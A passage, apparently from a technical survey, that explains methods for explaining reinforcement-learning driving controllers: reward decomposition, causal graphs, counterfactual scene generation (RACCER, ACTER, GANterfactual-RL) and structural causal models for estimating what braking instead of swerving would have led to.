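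The method suits small problems best. Yau and colleagues divided a pole-balancing task into 162 states with two actions, which gives 324 Q-values but about 105,000 map entries. The maps match the Q-values exactly only when the tables start at zero, so the exact match fails for neural networks, which start with random weights. They suggest mapping concepts that people understand instead of individual states, which would also make the maps much smaller.

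### Chains from action to goal

A belief map lists expected events without showing how one leads to another. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, add those links with a graph that runs from actions through intermediate variables to goals. In their main example, an agent plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and the graph has nine variables and four actions. Building a supply depot allows the agent to train more troops, which can destroy more enemy units and buildings. A person draws the graph, and a regression on the agent's training experience estimates how strongly each action affects each variable.

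To answer "Why action A?", the program:

1. finds the variable that A changes directly;
2. follows the arrows from it to every goal they reach;
3. reports that variable and the ones just before the goals, leaving out the steps between.

For the car, this might give "to move sideways, in order to clear the obstacle". To answer "Why not action B?", the program:

1. traces A's chain with the current values of the variables;
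2. traces B's chain, using the equations to estimate the values under which B would have been the better choice;
3. reports the variables whose values differ, along with A's goals.

Someone might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the model, barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program's explanation is that more depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings. For the car, the same steps might contrast the actual gap of 22 m with the 25 m needed for braking.

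Madumal and colleagues checked the models by using them to predict each agent's next action. With linear regression, the predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft and 84% in pole balancing, but only 57% for a walking robot. The method can't accurately handle actions that vary continuously, such as steering, braking and the robot's movements.

A larger problem is that the explanation comes from the graph, not from the calculation that chose the action. The program could therefore name the real obstacle even if the controller had swerved because of a shadow. Predicting the controller's actions well doesn't rule this out.

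### When each outcome is expected

A Q-value also hides timing. With the 100-point penalty and discounting used earlier, a collision score of −44 could mean a certain collision in 1.6 seconds or a 44% chance of one immediately. *Temporal policy decomposition*, the method that Ruggeri and colleagues propose, separates these cases by predicting an outcome *o* for each future step *h*:

$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\big], \qquad Q_o(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, O_h(s,a)$$

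If *o* is 1 when a collision happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of a collision at step *h*. If *o* is a reward, the formula shows how much of the Q-value comes from each step. Combining the two approaches shows when the controller expects each type of reward.

The method learns these numbers by estimating the total outcome over one step, two steps and so on, then subtracting each total from the next. It can learn from drives in which the car tried other actions, so it can predict outcomes for the foil as well as the fact.

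Ruggeri and colleagues tested it on a version of the taxi game with limited fuel and a 10% chance that traffic blocks each move. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed a pickup at steps 4–5 and a drop-off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, they showed the taxi refueling first and reaching the passenger at step 18 or later. Comparing the two showed that the policy changes its plan when fuel drops from 10 units to 9.

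In another state, the policy went south instead of east. Going south, the taxi would most likely collect the passenger at step 2 and deliver at step 7, but it had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refueling first. Comparing the predictions for both routes showed that the overall risk of running out was similar, and that the policy preferred south because the trip was shorter. Someone who saw only the predictions for going south might think the choice was reckless.

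For the car, the same kind of chart would show a near-certain collision 1.6 seconds after braking begins. The predictions have to extend far enough to include the outcomes that matter. With the discounting used earlier, up to 28% of the largest possible return lies more than 2.5 seconds ahead.

### Where a trade-off comes from

Some controllers accept weights for competing objectives, such as speed and energy use, and adjust their behavior to match those weights. Comparing Q-values shows how such a controller balanced its objectives in one choice, but not which recurring behaviors serve each objective. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) studies those behaviors by removing them from the training data.

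For each set of weights, they record 25 runs of the controller, cut them into overlapping segments of 20 steps, and group similar segments into clusters. They train one copy of the controller on all the segments and further copies with one cluster left out. For each objective *i*, they then measure the relative change in return:

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_{\text{all}} - R^i_{\text{without cluster}}}{R^i_{\text{all}}}$$

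One test used a simulated running robot that gave equal weight to speed and saving energy. Leaving out a cluster of short, slow hops raised the speed return by 34% and lowered the energy return by 15%. Leaving out a cluster of longer strides lowered the speed return by 29% and raised the energy return by 11%. The same method could be used to test whether a car's hard swerves mainly serve progress or safety.

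The results describe the retrained copies, which may differ from the original controller. Even the copy trained on every cluster had a speed return about 10% below the original's in this test. With speed weighted three times as heavily as energy, leaving out any one cluster changed the returns by less than 5%. That could mean that the clusters hardly matter, or that training on the remaining clusters produces much the same behavior. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each cluster requires training another controller. It explains a general trade-off, so it can't show why a car swerved on a particular occasion.

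### Showing both futures

People may find it easier to watch what would follow from each of two actions than to read the actions' scores. COViz, a tool by Amitai and colleagues, shows both outcomes in a video of a simulated drive. At every step, the program saves the situation, simulates what follows from the second-best action, then restores the situation and continues with the original choice. In the video, the agent's car is green. A red rectangle starts on top of it and follows the alternative path, so viewers can see where the two paths separate.

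The program can also select the most informative moments *s*ᵢ for a summary. It compares the estimated values of the states that the fact *p* and the foil *q* have reached after *k* steps:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \big|\,V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\,\big|$$

Amitai and colleagues first tried ranking moments by the difference in Q-values between actions. This picked moments when the car had a strong incentive to return to its original path, so the two videos were almost identical. Comparing the final states avoids this but ignores what happened on the way. If a car brakes hard and then recovers its speed and position, the formula gives the braking a low importance score.

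*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) calls the same kind of comparison "contrastive highlights" and shows it together with bars for the component Q-values. The bars show what the controller was trying to gain and the video shows what each action led to. User studies favored the combination over either one alone. The bars in the COViz study covered changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Each agent also lost 3 points for crashing, but collisions had no separate bar, so the bars could not show that an agent had changed lanes to avoid a crash.

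The controller also learned the values in the bars, while the simulator produced the video. If the bars show a large collision penalty for braking but the red car stops safely in the video, at least one of the two is wrong. An engineer would want to see the disagreement, but it might only confuse a passenger.

### Foils the controller has seldom tried

All these comparisons need an estimate for the action the car did not take. A well-trained car seldom brakes when it is too close to stop, so it has little experience of what would follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that their explanations need accurate values for such actions, which a controller learns only by trying the actions often enough during training.

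Ruggeri and colleagues compared their predicted probabilities with exact ones in the taxi game. The average squared errors were below 0.001 both for the actions that the policy chose and for the others. The largest errors were much less reassuring:

| Event | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refueling | 0.23 | 0.21 |
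| Running out of fuel | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Delay in traffic | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.28 | 0.78 |

For five of the six events, the worst error was larger for actions the policy had not chosen. A low average error is least informative about unusual events, which are the ones passengers and investigators tend to ask about.

A wrong estimate can still explain an action if the controller used it to choose. If the controller swerved because its collision score greatly overstated the risk of braking, that score explains the swerve, as the misjudged tyre grip did in the earlier example. But if the same error is in a predictor that someone trained separately, an explanation based on it may be wrong about both the risk of braking and the reason for the swerve.

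*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) avoids the second problem by building the predictions into the controller. The controller predicts human-chosen features of the future, then calculates its Q-values from those predictions. Even a wrong prediction is therefore part of the real reason for the action. However, the network combines the features nonlinearly, so it can be hard to tell how much each one contributed.

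### Who chooses the components

The explanation also depends on how the designers divided the reward into components. Suppose they had combined collisions and adjacent-lane traffic into one component called "safety". In the earlier example, the differences would then be +4 for safety, +1 for comfort and +4 for progress. Swerving would look better on every component, and the explanation would no longer show the risk to the car behind, even though the controller and its choice were the same.

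In standard reward decomposition, designers divide the reward into components before training (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Some researchers have tried to have the computer find the components instead. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier methods of this kind made the controller perform worse. Components that a computer finds also lack names that a passenger would understand.

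Another option is to divide the reward after training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code that calculates the reward and asks it to rewrite the code as separate, named components. An engineer can check that the new components add up to the old reward. But the component Q-values then have to be learned from further experience, so they may not match the values the controller originally used.

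Some driving rewards multiply terms instead of adding them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one system that rewards progress along the route and multiplies the reward by a penalty factor for infractions. *DriveZero* (2026) multiplies six scores for driving quality, including comfort and time to collision, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a very bad score on another. It uses a fixed rule to divide the whole reward into eight components that add up to it.

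That total can be exact even though the shares depend partly on convention. Suppose the comfort and safety scores are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. Raising either score to 1 would add 0.25, but raising both would add 0.75. The remaining 0.25 comes from raising them together, just as part of the reason for swerving came from the short gap and the free lane together. The designers choose how to divide that 0.25 between comfort and safety, and a bar chart of the shares would not show which rule they used.

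### Controllers that never had a reward

A controller that learns by imitating people may have no reward to decompose. Researchers can infer a reward that would account for the human driving, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. However, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that human drivers make small mistakes and have their own styles, so several rewards can fit the same recordings. Even a reward that fits perfectly may only describe how a sensible driver would weigh the options, because the network could have reached the same action by copying a pattern, without calculating any consequences.

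Some methods do not need rewards. Temporal policy decomposition can predict events such as collisions or lane departures for any policy, and COViz-style videos need only a simulator and a way to choose the foil. These methods show what each action would lead to under the imitating controller, but not that the controller chose the action for that reason.

A third response is to give the controller Q-values that do affect its choices. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) starts with a trained planner and simulates what would happen if it took other actions. It uses this data to train four Q-values, one each for following the route, staying near the lane center, avoiding collisions and keeping to a suitable speed. Their weighted sum guides the choice of path. In one test, when a car cut in from the right, the adapted planner braked and gave way,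 which the original planner had failed to do.

This approach also trains the Q-values on more of the likely foils, because the training data include actions that the planner would not normally take. Comparing the four scores for swerving with those for braking can then show why the system chose one path over the other. The comparison can't show why the original network proposed those paths, and if the network never proposed braking, there are no braking scores to compare.

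## What would have had to be different for it to brake?

A controller may brake in other scenes even if it computes no score for braking in the one where it swerved. We can therefore explain the swerve by looking for a counterfactual input, which in this case is the most similar scene where the same controller brakes.

### The smallest change that flips the choice

The usual method comes from research on models that classify data. As Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, explain, Wachter and colleagues searched for an input that changes the model's output but stays close to the original. Later researchers added a term for realism. For the car, the search minimizes

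$$L(x') = \lambda\,\big(f(x') - 1\big)^2 + d(x,x') + \mu\,u(x')$$

Here *x* is the actual input, *x′* is the altered one, and *f(x′)* is the probability that the controller brakes. *d* is the distance between the two inputs, and *u* measures how unrealistic *x′* is, for example by its distance from the nearest situation in the logs. The weights λ and μ set the balance between the terms.

Suppose the controller brakes if it calculates that it can stop in time or if the next lane is blocked. Several changes would then have made it brake instead of swerve. To compare them, someone has to decide how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed. The table divides each change by a chosen scale and adds the results.

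| Change | Distance if 10 m counts as much as 5 m/s | Distance if 10 m counts as much as 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 25 m instead of 22 m | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Speed just under 18.8 m/s instead of 20 m/s | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Gap of 23.2 m and speed of 19.25 m/s | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Truck in the next lane (counts as 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The controller is the same in both columns, but the smallest change is to the speed in one and to the gap in the other. With the first scale, measuring distance as a straight line instead of a sum would make the mixed change the smallest, at 0.19.

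A search can also miss the answer. The earlier controller's probability of swerving falls from 99.8% at 22 m to 0.2% at 28 m. With λ = 1 and distance measured in units of 10 m, another metre of gap near 22 m lowers the first term by only about 0.01 but raises the distance term by 0.1. A search that follows the slope therefore stays at 22 m, where the total is 0.995, and misses the lower total of 0.41 at 26 m. One alternative, called growing spheres, tests random inputs at increasing distances until one flips the choice. It then restores the original values one at a time for as long as the choice stays flipped.

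The search also needs a definite foil, because removing the obstacle would make the car carry on, not brake.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe several ways to choose among the possible answers. Users can rule out changes to certain features, or researchers can favor answers that change few features. A changed feature should also agree with the features that depend on it. Lowering the speed reading makes little sense if the camera images still show the road passing at 20 m/s. Other methods return a varied set of answers, or a *Pareto set*, in which no answer is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one.

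The best answer for the car depends on who is asking. The speed answer is useful to a fleet operator, who can lower the speed limit. The truck is the largest change in the table, but it is the one that shows whether the controller checks the next lane.

### Generating altered images

Few combinations of pixels look like a road, so researchers have trained neural networks to draw the altered scenes.

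Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this for Atari games. They trained one network to summarize a frame without revealing which action the agent would take, and another to redraw the frame from that summary and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, their program searches near the agent's internal representation of the frame for a point at which the desired action is likely. The second network then redraws the frame from the original summary and the action probabilities at that point.

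Thirty people rated the results for realism on a scale from 1 to 6, giving them an average of 4.0, compared with 5.0 for real frames and 1.9 for a simplified version of the method. Some images were impossible, such as one with two copies of the player's submarine. The images still helped another 30 people tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see its own ship: 57% succeeded after watching videos, and 90% after also seeing the counterfactuals. A further group saw the closest real frames in which the agent acted differently, but these did not help. Even among 25 million recorded frames, the closest match was sometimes a very different scene.

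Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treated the task as image translation, like turning a picture of a horse into one of a zebra. They sorted frames by the action the agent chose and trained a network to translate from one group to another. For the car, it would turn swerving scenes into braking scenes. Training rewards images that look real and that a second network assigns to the desired action. It also requires that translating an image back recovers the original, which discourages unnecessary changes:

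$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\big\rVert_1$$

*G* is the translating network, *s* the original frame, *a* the agent's action and *a′* the foil.

The translated images produced the desired action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for the earlier method. One likely reason for the failures is that the second network only learns to imitate the agent's choices, so an image can change that network's output without changing the agent's action. Anyone with a copy of the agent can catch these failures by running it on the translated image.

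Two methods from the car-parts maker Valeo apply the idea to dashcam pictures. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) keeps the layout of the scene and changes the appearance of regions such as the road or the cars. Users can limit the changes to chosen regions. In one example, to change the decision from "move forward" to "stop", the method faded the green traffic lights and lit the brake lights of the cars ahead. It also slightly altered the road texture, which may mean the driving model had learned an irrelevant cue. Jacob and colleagues score their images by how closely they resemble real ones and how many attributes have changed.

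*OCTET* (2023) instead represents a scene as a collection of objects. According to a later version of the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021), this allows the search to move objects as well as change their appearance. OCTET could therefore move the van from 22 m to 25 m, which STEEX could not do.

Valeo (2025) reports a test of counterfactual explanations with two groups of 20 people. Those who saw the explanations predicted the model's decisions correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. They were also better at finding a bias in the model (65% against 0%). However, the models in these driving examples classify single pictures and do not drive a car.

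Users who choose what to edit may overlook what the model depends on. *SAFE* (2023) instead uses a saliency map to direct the changes toward the parts of the picture that most influence the model. This can produce images closer to the point where the decision flips, but errors in the map may misdirect the search.

### Similar scenes can be far apart

All of these image methods measure closeness by appearance. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that for a controller, it also matters how many actions separate two states. The opposite side of a motorway is only a few metres away, but a car may have to drive several kilometres to the next junction to get there. Some states cannot be reached at all. In one of their examples, a standard method is used to explain a chess move, and it returns a very similar position that cannot be reached from the actual one by legal moves.

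The order of events can also show that two apparently different answers are the same. If the car starts braking 25 m from the obstacle, it slows to just under 18.8 m/s by the time it is 22 m away. The longer gap and the lower speed in the table therefore both describe a car that started braking about 0.15 seconds sooner. This controller brakes whenever it calculates that it can stop, so it would have braked if it had detected the obstacle three steps earlier. An engineer should look at why detection came so late.

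Looking ahead from the 22 m point gives no such answer, because each metre of braking at 8 m/s² reduces both the gap and the stopping distance by 1 m. The car therefore remains 3 m short for as long as it brakes.

Psychologists distinguish a *counterfactual* ("had the car braked sooner") from a *prefactual* ("if the car brakes now"). The two differ only in wording for a model that makes a single prediction, but for a controller, finding a counterfactual requires a search through past actions and finding a prefactual requires a search through possible future ones.

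Gajcin and Dusparic would also allow changes to things other than the scene, such as the controller's goal or the weight it gives to competing objectives. With the penalties used earlier, swerving scores −5 and braking to a stop about −48. If the penalty for leaving the lane were 50 points instead of 5, a controller comparing these two maneuvers would brake on the same road.

### RACCER: searching forward

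In Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, the search covers sequences of actions *A* that lead from the current state *x* to one in which the controller would choose the foil *a′*. It minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities:

$$L = w_1\,\underbrace{\text{len}(A)}_{\text{reachability}} + w_2\,\underbrace{\Big(1 - \prod_{a \in A} p(a)\Big)}_{\text{fidelity}} + w_3\,\underbrace{\big(1 - P[\text{controller chooses } a']\big)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

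The first is the number of actions. The second is low when the controller would be likely to take those actions, with *p(a)* calculated from its Q-values. The third is low when the sequence reliably leads to the foil despite random events, and the program estimates it by simulating the sequence 10 times. RACCER explores a tree of possible futures, concentrating on promising branches, and keeps only states in which the controller chooses the foil.

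The fidelity term becomes less useful when time steps are short. If each action has a probability of 95%, a particular sequence of 20 actions has a probability of 36%, so at 20 steps a second, a typical second of driving would look unlikely.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games with random events:

| | Dragon game: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
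|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Answers that produce the foil | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Uncertainty (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Most of the questions RACCER left unanswered concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take in that situation. The uncertainty scores exaggerate RACCER's advantage, because GANterfactual-RL received the worst possible score whenever the state it generated did not appear in a limited search of the agent's possible futures. In a user study with 121 people, those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group.

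In the swerve example, a forward search could find a future in which a truck pulls into the next lane and the controller brakes, but it could not look back and find that the controller missed a chance to detect the obstacle sooner.

### ACTER: changing earlier actions

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) instead starts from a failure, such as a crash, and looks for changes to the last few actions that would have prevented it. In the paper's example, a car crashes and a counterfactual image shows it safely in the left lane. But another vehicle was blocking the way to that lane, so only a move to the right could have helped.

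ACTER first requires that the new sequence avoid the failure when everything outside the agent's control happens as before. Among the sequences that pass, it looks for four qualities:

- The new actions differ little from the original ones.
- Few actions change.
- The changes come late in the sequence.
- The sequence also works when random events turn out differently.

The program repeatedly mutates and combines sequences and keeps a Pareto set. From that set, one user can choose to slow down a little and another to change lanes.

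The researchers collected 247 crashes in a highway simulator and let ACTER change the last five actions before each one. It found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes, compared with 53% for the best of five simpler methods. Its solutions also worked in 85% of simulations with different traffic, compared with at most 76% for the other methods. However, the simpler methods could change only one action, while ACTER could change all five.

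The second test was watering a tomato plant, where the amount of water could vary continuously. ACTER found a way to save the plant in all 62 failed runs. But the reported chance of success in different weather was 0.0 for every method, so these solutions may have worked only in the original weather. A car's steering and braking also vary continuously, and a solution that depends on exact values could also fail if conditions changed.

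People did not learn more from these sequences than from seeing only which action to change. In a study with 60 participants, both groups identified the right action in about 42% of new crashes, but those who saw ACTER's full explanations were more confident, which worried the researchers.

One could apply ACTER to the swerve by counting leaving the lane as the failure. ACTER might then recommend braking three steps sooner. That would show how to avoid the swerve but not why the controller chose it, because ACTER imposes the new actions without checking whether the controller would ever take them.

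### Four generators on one task

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) put several of these methods into one software library called EARL in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. A self-adaptive system changes its own behavior as conditions change. Their example is a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations, modeled on New York's. The controller receives 38 numbers, including weather and bike counts, and decides how many bikes to move from one station to another.

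They tested three versions of RACCER and a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to work with numbers instead of images. The original RACCER searches forward using a tree search, RACCER-Advance searches forward using the same kind of evolutionary search as ACTER, and RACCER-Rewind changes past actions. Each method had to explain 100 decisions.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
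|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | Over half a day | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible answers | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four found an answer 99% of the time. GANterfactual-RL was the only one to produce impossible situations, such as more bikes at a station than it can hold, because the others search only states that the simulator can reach. After training, it is also the only one fast enough to answer a passenger during the drive. Even the original RACCER changed about 12 of the 38 numbers on average, which is a lot to read for a single decision.

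The researchers accepted any change of action as an answer, including moving one more or one fewer bike. The results therefore don't show how well the methods explain why the controller chose one action over a particular alternative.

Gajcin and colleagues say that earlier work on controllers used counterfactual explanations only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. ACTER's highway and farm simulators are partial exceptions, but they are also simplified, as is a five-station bike network.

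### Edits that exploit a quirk

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, since both come from searching for a small change that alters the output. In their view, the two differ in what the changes mean. A passenger learns something from "the van was farther away" but not from a list of slightly altered pixel values. Olson and colleagues similarly warn against judging a counterfactual by how strongly the agent prefers the new action, because adversarial examples can score just as well.

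The usual response is to limit the search to meaningful changes, such as moving an object, or to states that a simulator can reach. But this can hide a real fault. If a faint pattern in the road surface makes the controller brake, an engineer needs to know, and a generator that only moves vehicles will never find it.

It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of search and then test what they find. If a generated image adds a truck and also darkens the road, the engineer can make each change separately. The engineer can then put a different truck in a different scene and see whether the controller brakes again. Removing objects can also test the reasons a driving model gives in words.

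### Edits that contradict earlier frames

Many controllers use several recent frames to judge motion. The Atari agents described above receive four, but both image generators redraw only one. To test their images, Huber and colleagues repeat the new frame four times. For a car travelling at 20 m/s with frames 0.05 seconds apart, the choice makes a large difference:

| Gap in the last four frames | What the frames imply about the van |
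|---|---|
| 25, 24, 23, 22 m (original) | It is standing still |
| 25, 24, 23, 25 m (last frame edited) | It has shot forward at 60 m/s |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 m (edited frame repeated) | It is driving at the car's own speed |
| 28, 27, 26, 25 m (all four edited) | It is standing still |

Only the last row tests how the controller would respond to a stationary van 25 m ahead. The other edits also change the van's apparent speed, so a different action could result from either change. Methods that run a simulator, such as RACCER and ACTER, avoid this problem because each frame follows from the one before. If the controller has a longer memory, the altered run has to start early enough to fill that memory with consistent observations.

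### One step of braking is not a maneuver

Even a realistic and consistent change may alter only the next command. Olson and colleagues say their method does not address the long-term effects of following a policy. If a false distance reading makes the car brake for one step but the next reading is correct, the car will still end up swerving.

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest asking what would change the agent's plan, rather than what would change its next action. For the car, this means running the controller forward from each altered scene and accepting only those in which it brakes to a stop. That takes much longer than checking one command, and the result also depends on how the simulated car and traffic respond.

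The smallest change is especially likely to fail this test, because it puts the controller at the point where its choice flips. Suppose the gap is exactly 25 m, but the brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² the controller assumes. The controller starts to brake, but one step later it calculates that it needs 24.07 m to stop and has only 24.01 m, so it swerves. With a gap of 27 m, it would keep braking and stop about 0.3 m short of the obstacle.

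## What would have happened if it had braked?

Whether the swerve was necessary depends on what would have happened if the controller had braked. Estimating this counterfactual outcome means using what is known about this particular occasion, including facts learned only afterwards, such as how alert the driver behind was. A prediction instead averages over everything that might happen.

### Infer, change, recompute

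Suppose the obstacle is a stopped van 40 m ahead, and another car is following 20 m behind. Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. If the autonomous car brakes at 8 m/s², it will stop in 25 m, well short of the van, but the car behind might hit it. Even if the driver behind brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 20 m for every second they take to react, so the cars collide if the driver takes more than 1 second. Say 70% of drivers react in 0.7 seconds, while the other 30% are distracted and take 1.5 seconds. The predicted chance of a rear-end collision from braking is then 30%.

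The car clears the lane 0.89 seconds after it starts to swerve, which is when the driver behind first sees the van. The rear camera shows that driver starting to brake at 1.59 seconds.

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Two equations are enough here:

$$t_{\text{brake}} = t_{\text{cue}}(A) + U, \qquad \text{final gap after braking} = 20 - 20\,t_{\text{brake}}$$

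*A* is the car's action, and *t*_cue is the moment when the driver behind first has a reason to brake. That is 0.89 seconds if the car swerves and 0 if it brakes, because its brake lights come on at once. The noise term *U* is the driver's reaction time. Answering the question takes three steps:

1. **Infer the noise from what happened.** The driver braked at 1.59 seconds, so *U* = 1.59 − 0.89 = 0.70 seconds.
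2. **Change the action.** Set *A* to braking and leave *U* alone.
3. **Recompute.** The driver now brakes at 0.70 seconds and stops 6 m behind the car.

| Method | When the driver behind brakes | What braking leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | After 0.7 s (70%) or 1.5 s (30%) | A 30% chance of a collision |
| Replaying the driver's recorded movements | After 1.59 s | A collision at a closing speed of 12.7 m/s |
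| Structural causal model | After 0.70 s | No collision |

The replay gives the wrong answer because the recorded driver was responding to the van, which appeared late. The driver would have seen brake lights sooner. Without a rear camera, we would know nothing about *U*, and the structural causal model would give the same 30% as the prediction.

None of this changes why the car swerved, because with the penalties used earlier, a 30% risk of a collision counts for more than leaving the lane.

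For a controller that acts in steps, the model has one such equation per step, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$, and the noise $u_t$ is inferred separately for each. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, point out that knowing the probability of each next state is enough to make predictions, but not to work out what would have happened after a different action. That also requires knowing the function $f$.

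### Between 20% and 100%

The example assumed that a driver reacts as quickly to brake lights as to a van. No log can confirm this for a particular occasion, because the driver sees only one of the two. The problem is worse when the log records little more than the outcome.

Suppose the car swerves and crashes, and we want to know whether braking would have avoided the crash. In many tests of similar scenes, swerving ended in a crash 50% of the time and braking 40% of the time. These rates don't settle the question because they don't show how often both actions would crash in the same scene. Each scene belongs to one of four types: both actions crash, only swerving does, only braking does, or neither does. The three columns below divide 100 scenes among these types in different ways, and all three fit the test results.

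| Type of scene | Fewest crashes avoided | Outcomes unrelated | Most crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Crash only after swerving | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Crash only after braking | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| No crash either way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| **Chance that braking would have avoided this crash** | 10/50 = 20% | 30/50 = 60% | 50/50 = 100% |

Braking leads to a crash in 40 scenes, so at most 40 of the 50 crashes after swerving would have happened anyway, and braking would have avoided at least 10. It would have avoided all 50 if the 40 braking crashes all fall among the 50 scenes where swerving is safe.

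Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the *probability of necessity* (PN). With *p*ₛ for the crash rate after swerving and *p*_b for the rate after braking, the bounds are

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_s - p_b)}{p_s} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_s,\; 1 - p_b)}{p_s}$$

They proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions, so a million more tests would still leave 20% to 100%.

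Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility when an exposure more than doubles the risk, since the lower bound on the probability of necessity then exceeds 50%. Here, swerving raises the risk by a factor of only 1.25. The swerve may still have caused the crash, but these figures are not enough to show that it probably did.

The formula also assumes that the choice of action is unrelated to how dangerous the scene is, which is false for a competent controller. Suppose the controller brakes in the safer half of scenes and crashes in 10% of them, but would crash in 40% of all scenes if forced to brake in every one. Braking would then have led to a crash in 70% of the scenes where the controller swerved, and the bounds for a crash after swerving become 0% to 60%. Calculating these bounds requires both driving logs and tests with a forced action.

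Extra causal knowledge can tighten the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows this for cases where only part of the causal structure is known. The strongest common assumption is *monotonicity*, which here means that braking, the safer action on average, never causes a crash that swerving would have avoided. The third row of the table is then zero, and the answer is exactly 20%. But braking can cause such a crash when a distracted driver is close behind, so the third row may not be zero.

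### The Gumbel-max model

A simulator can rerun a scene with the same random numbers and a different action, but this doesn't settle what would have happened. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows why with an example in which a program chooses among four outcomes. The program gives each outcome an interval between 0 and 1, as long as its probability, and draws a random number to select one of the intervals.

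| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the actual action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Outcome 2 happened, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same number produces outcome 3 if the program lays out the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but outcome 4 if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. The order is an arbitrary programming choice that doesn't affect the probabilities.

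Oberst and Sontag object to the first answer, because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. They propose a rule called *counterfactual stability*: the outcome can change from *i* to *j* only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of *j* by more than it multiplies the probability of *i*. Their *Gumbel-max* model obeys this rule. It adds a random bonus *g*ⱼ to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total happens:

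$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \big[\log P(j \mid s_t, a_t) + g_j\big], \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$$

Each *u*ⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. To get a counterfactual, one draws bonuses consistent with what happened, switches to the other action's probabilities, and finds the new winner.

In the crash example, a crash and a safe outcome were equally likely after swerving, so the crash must have had the larger bonus, which happens in 50 scenes out of 100. After braking, a crash still occurs if its bonus is larger by more than log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which happens in 40 of the 100. Braking therefore avoids 10 of the 50 crashes, or 20%. With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so the model always gives the lower end of the range when the alternative action is safer on average.

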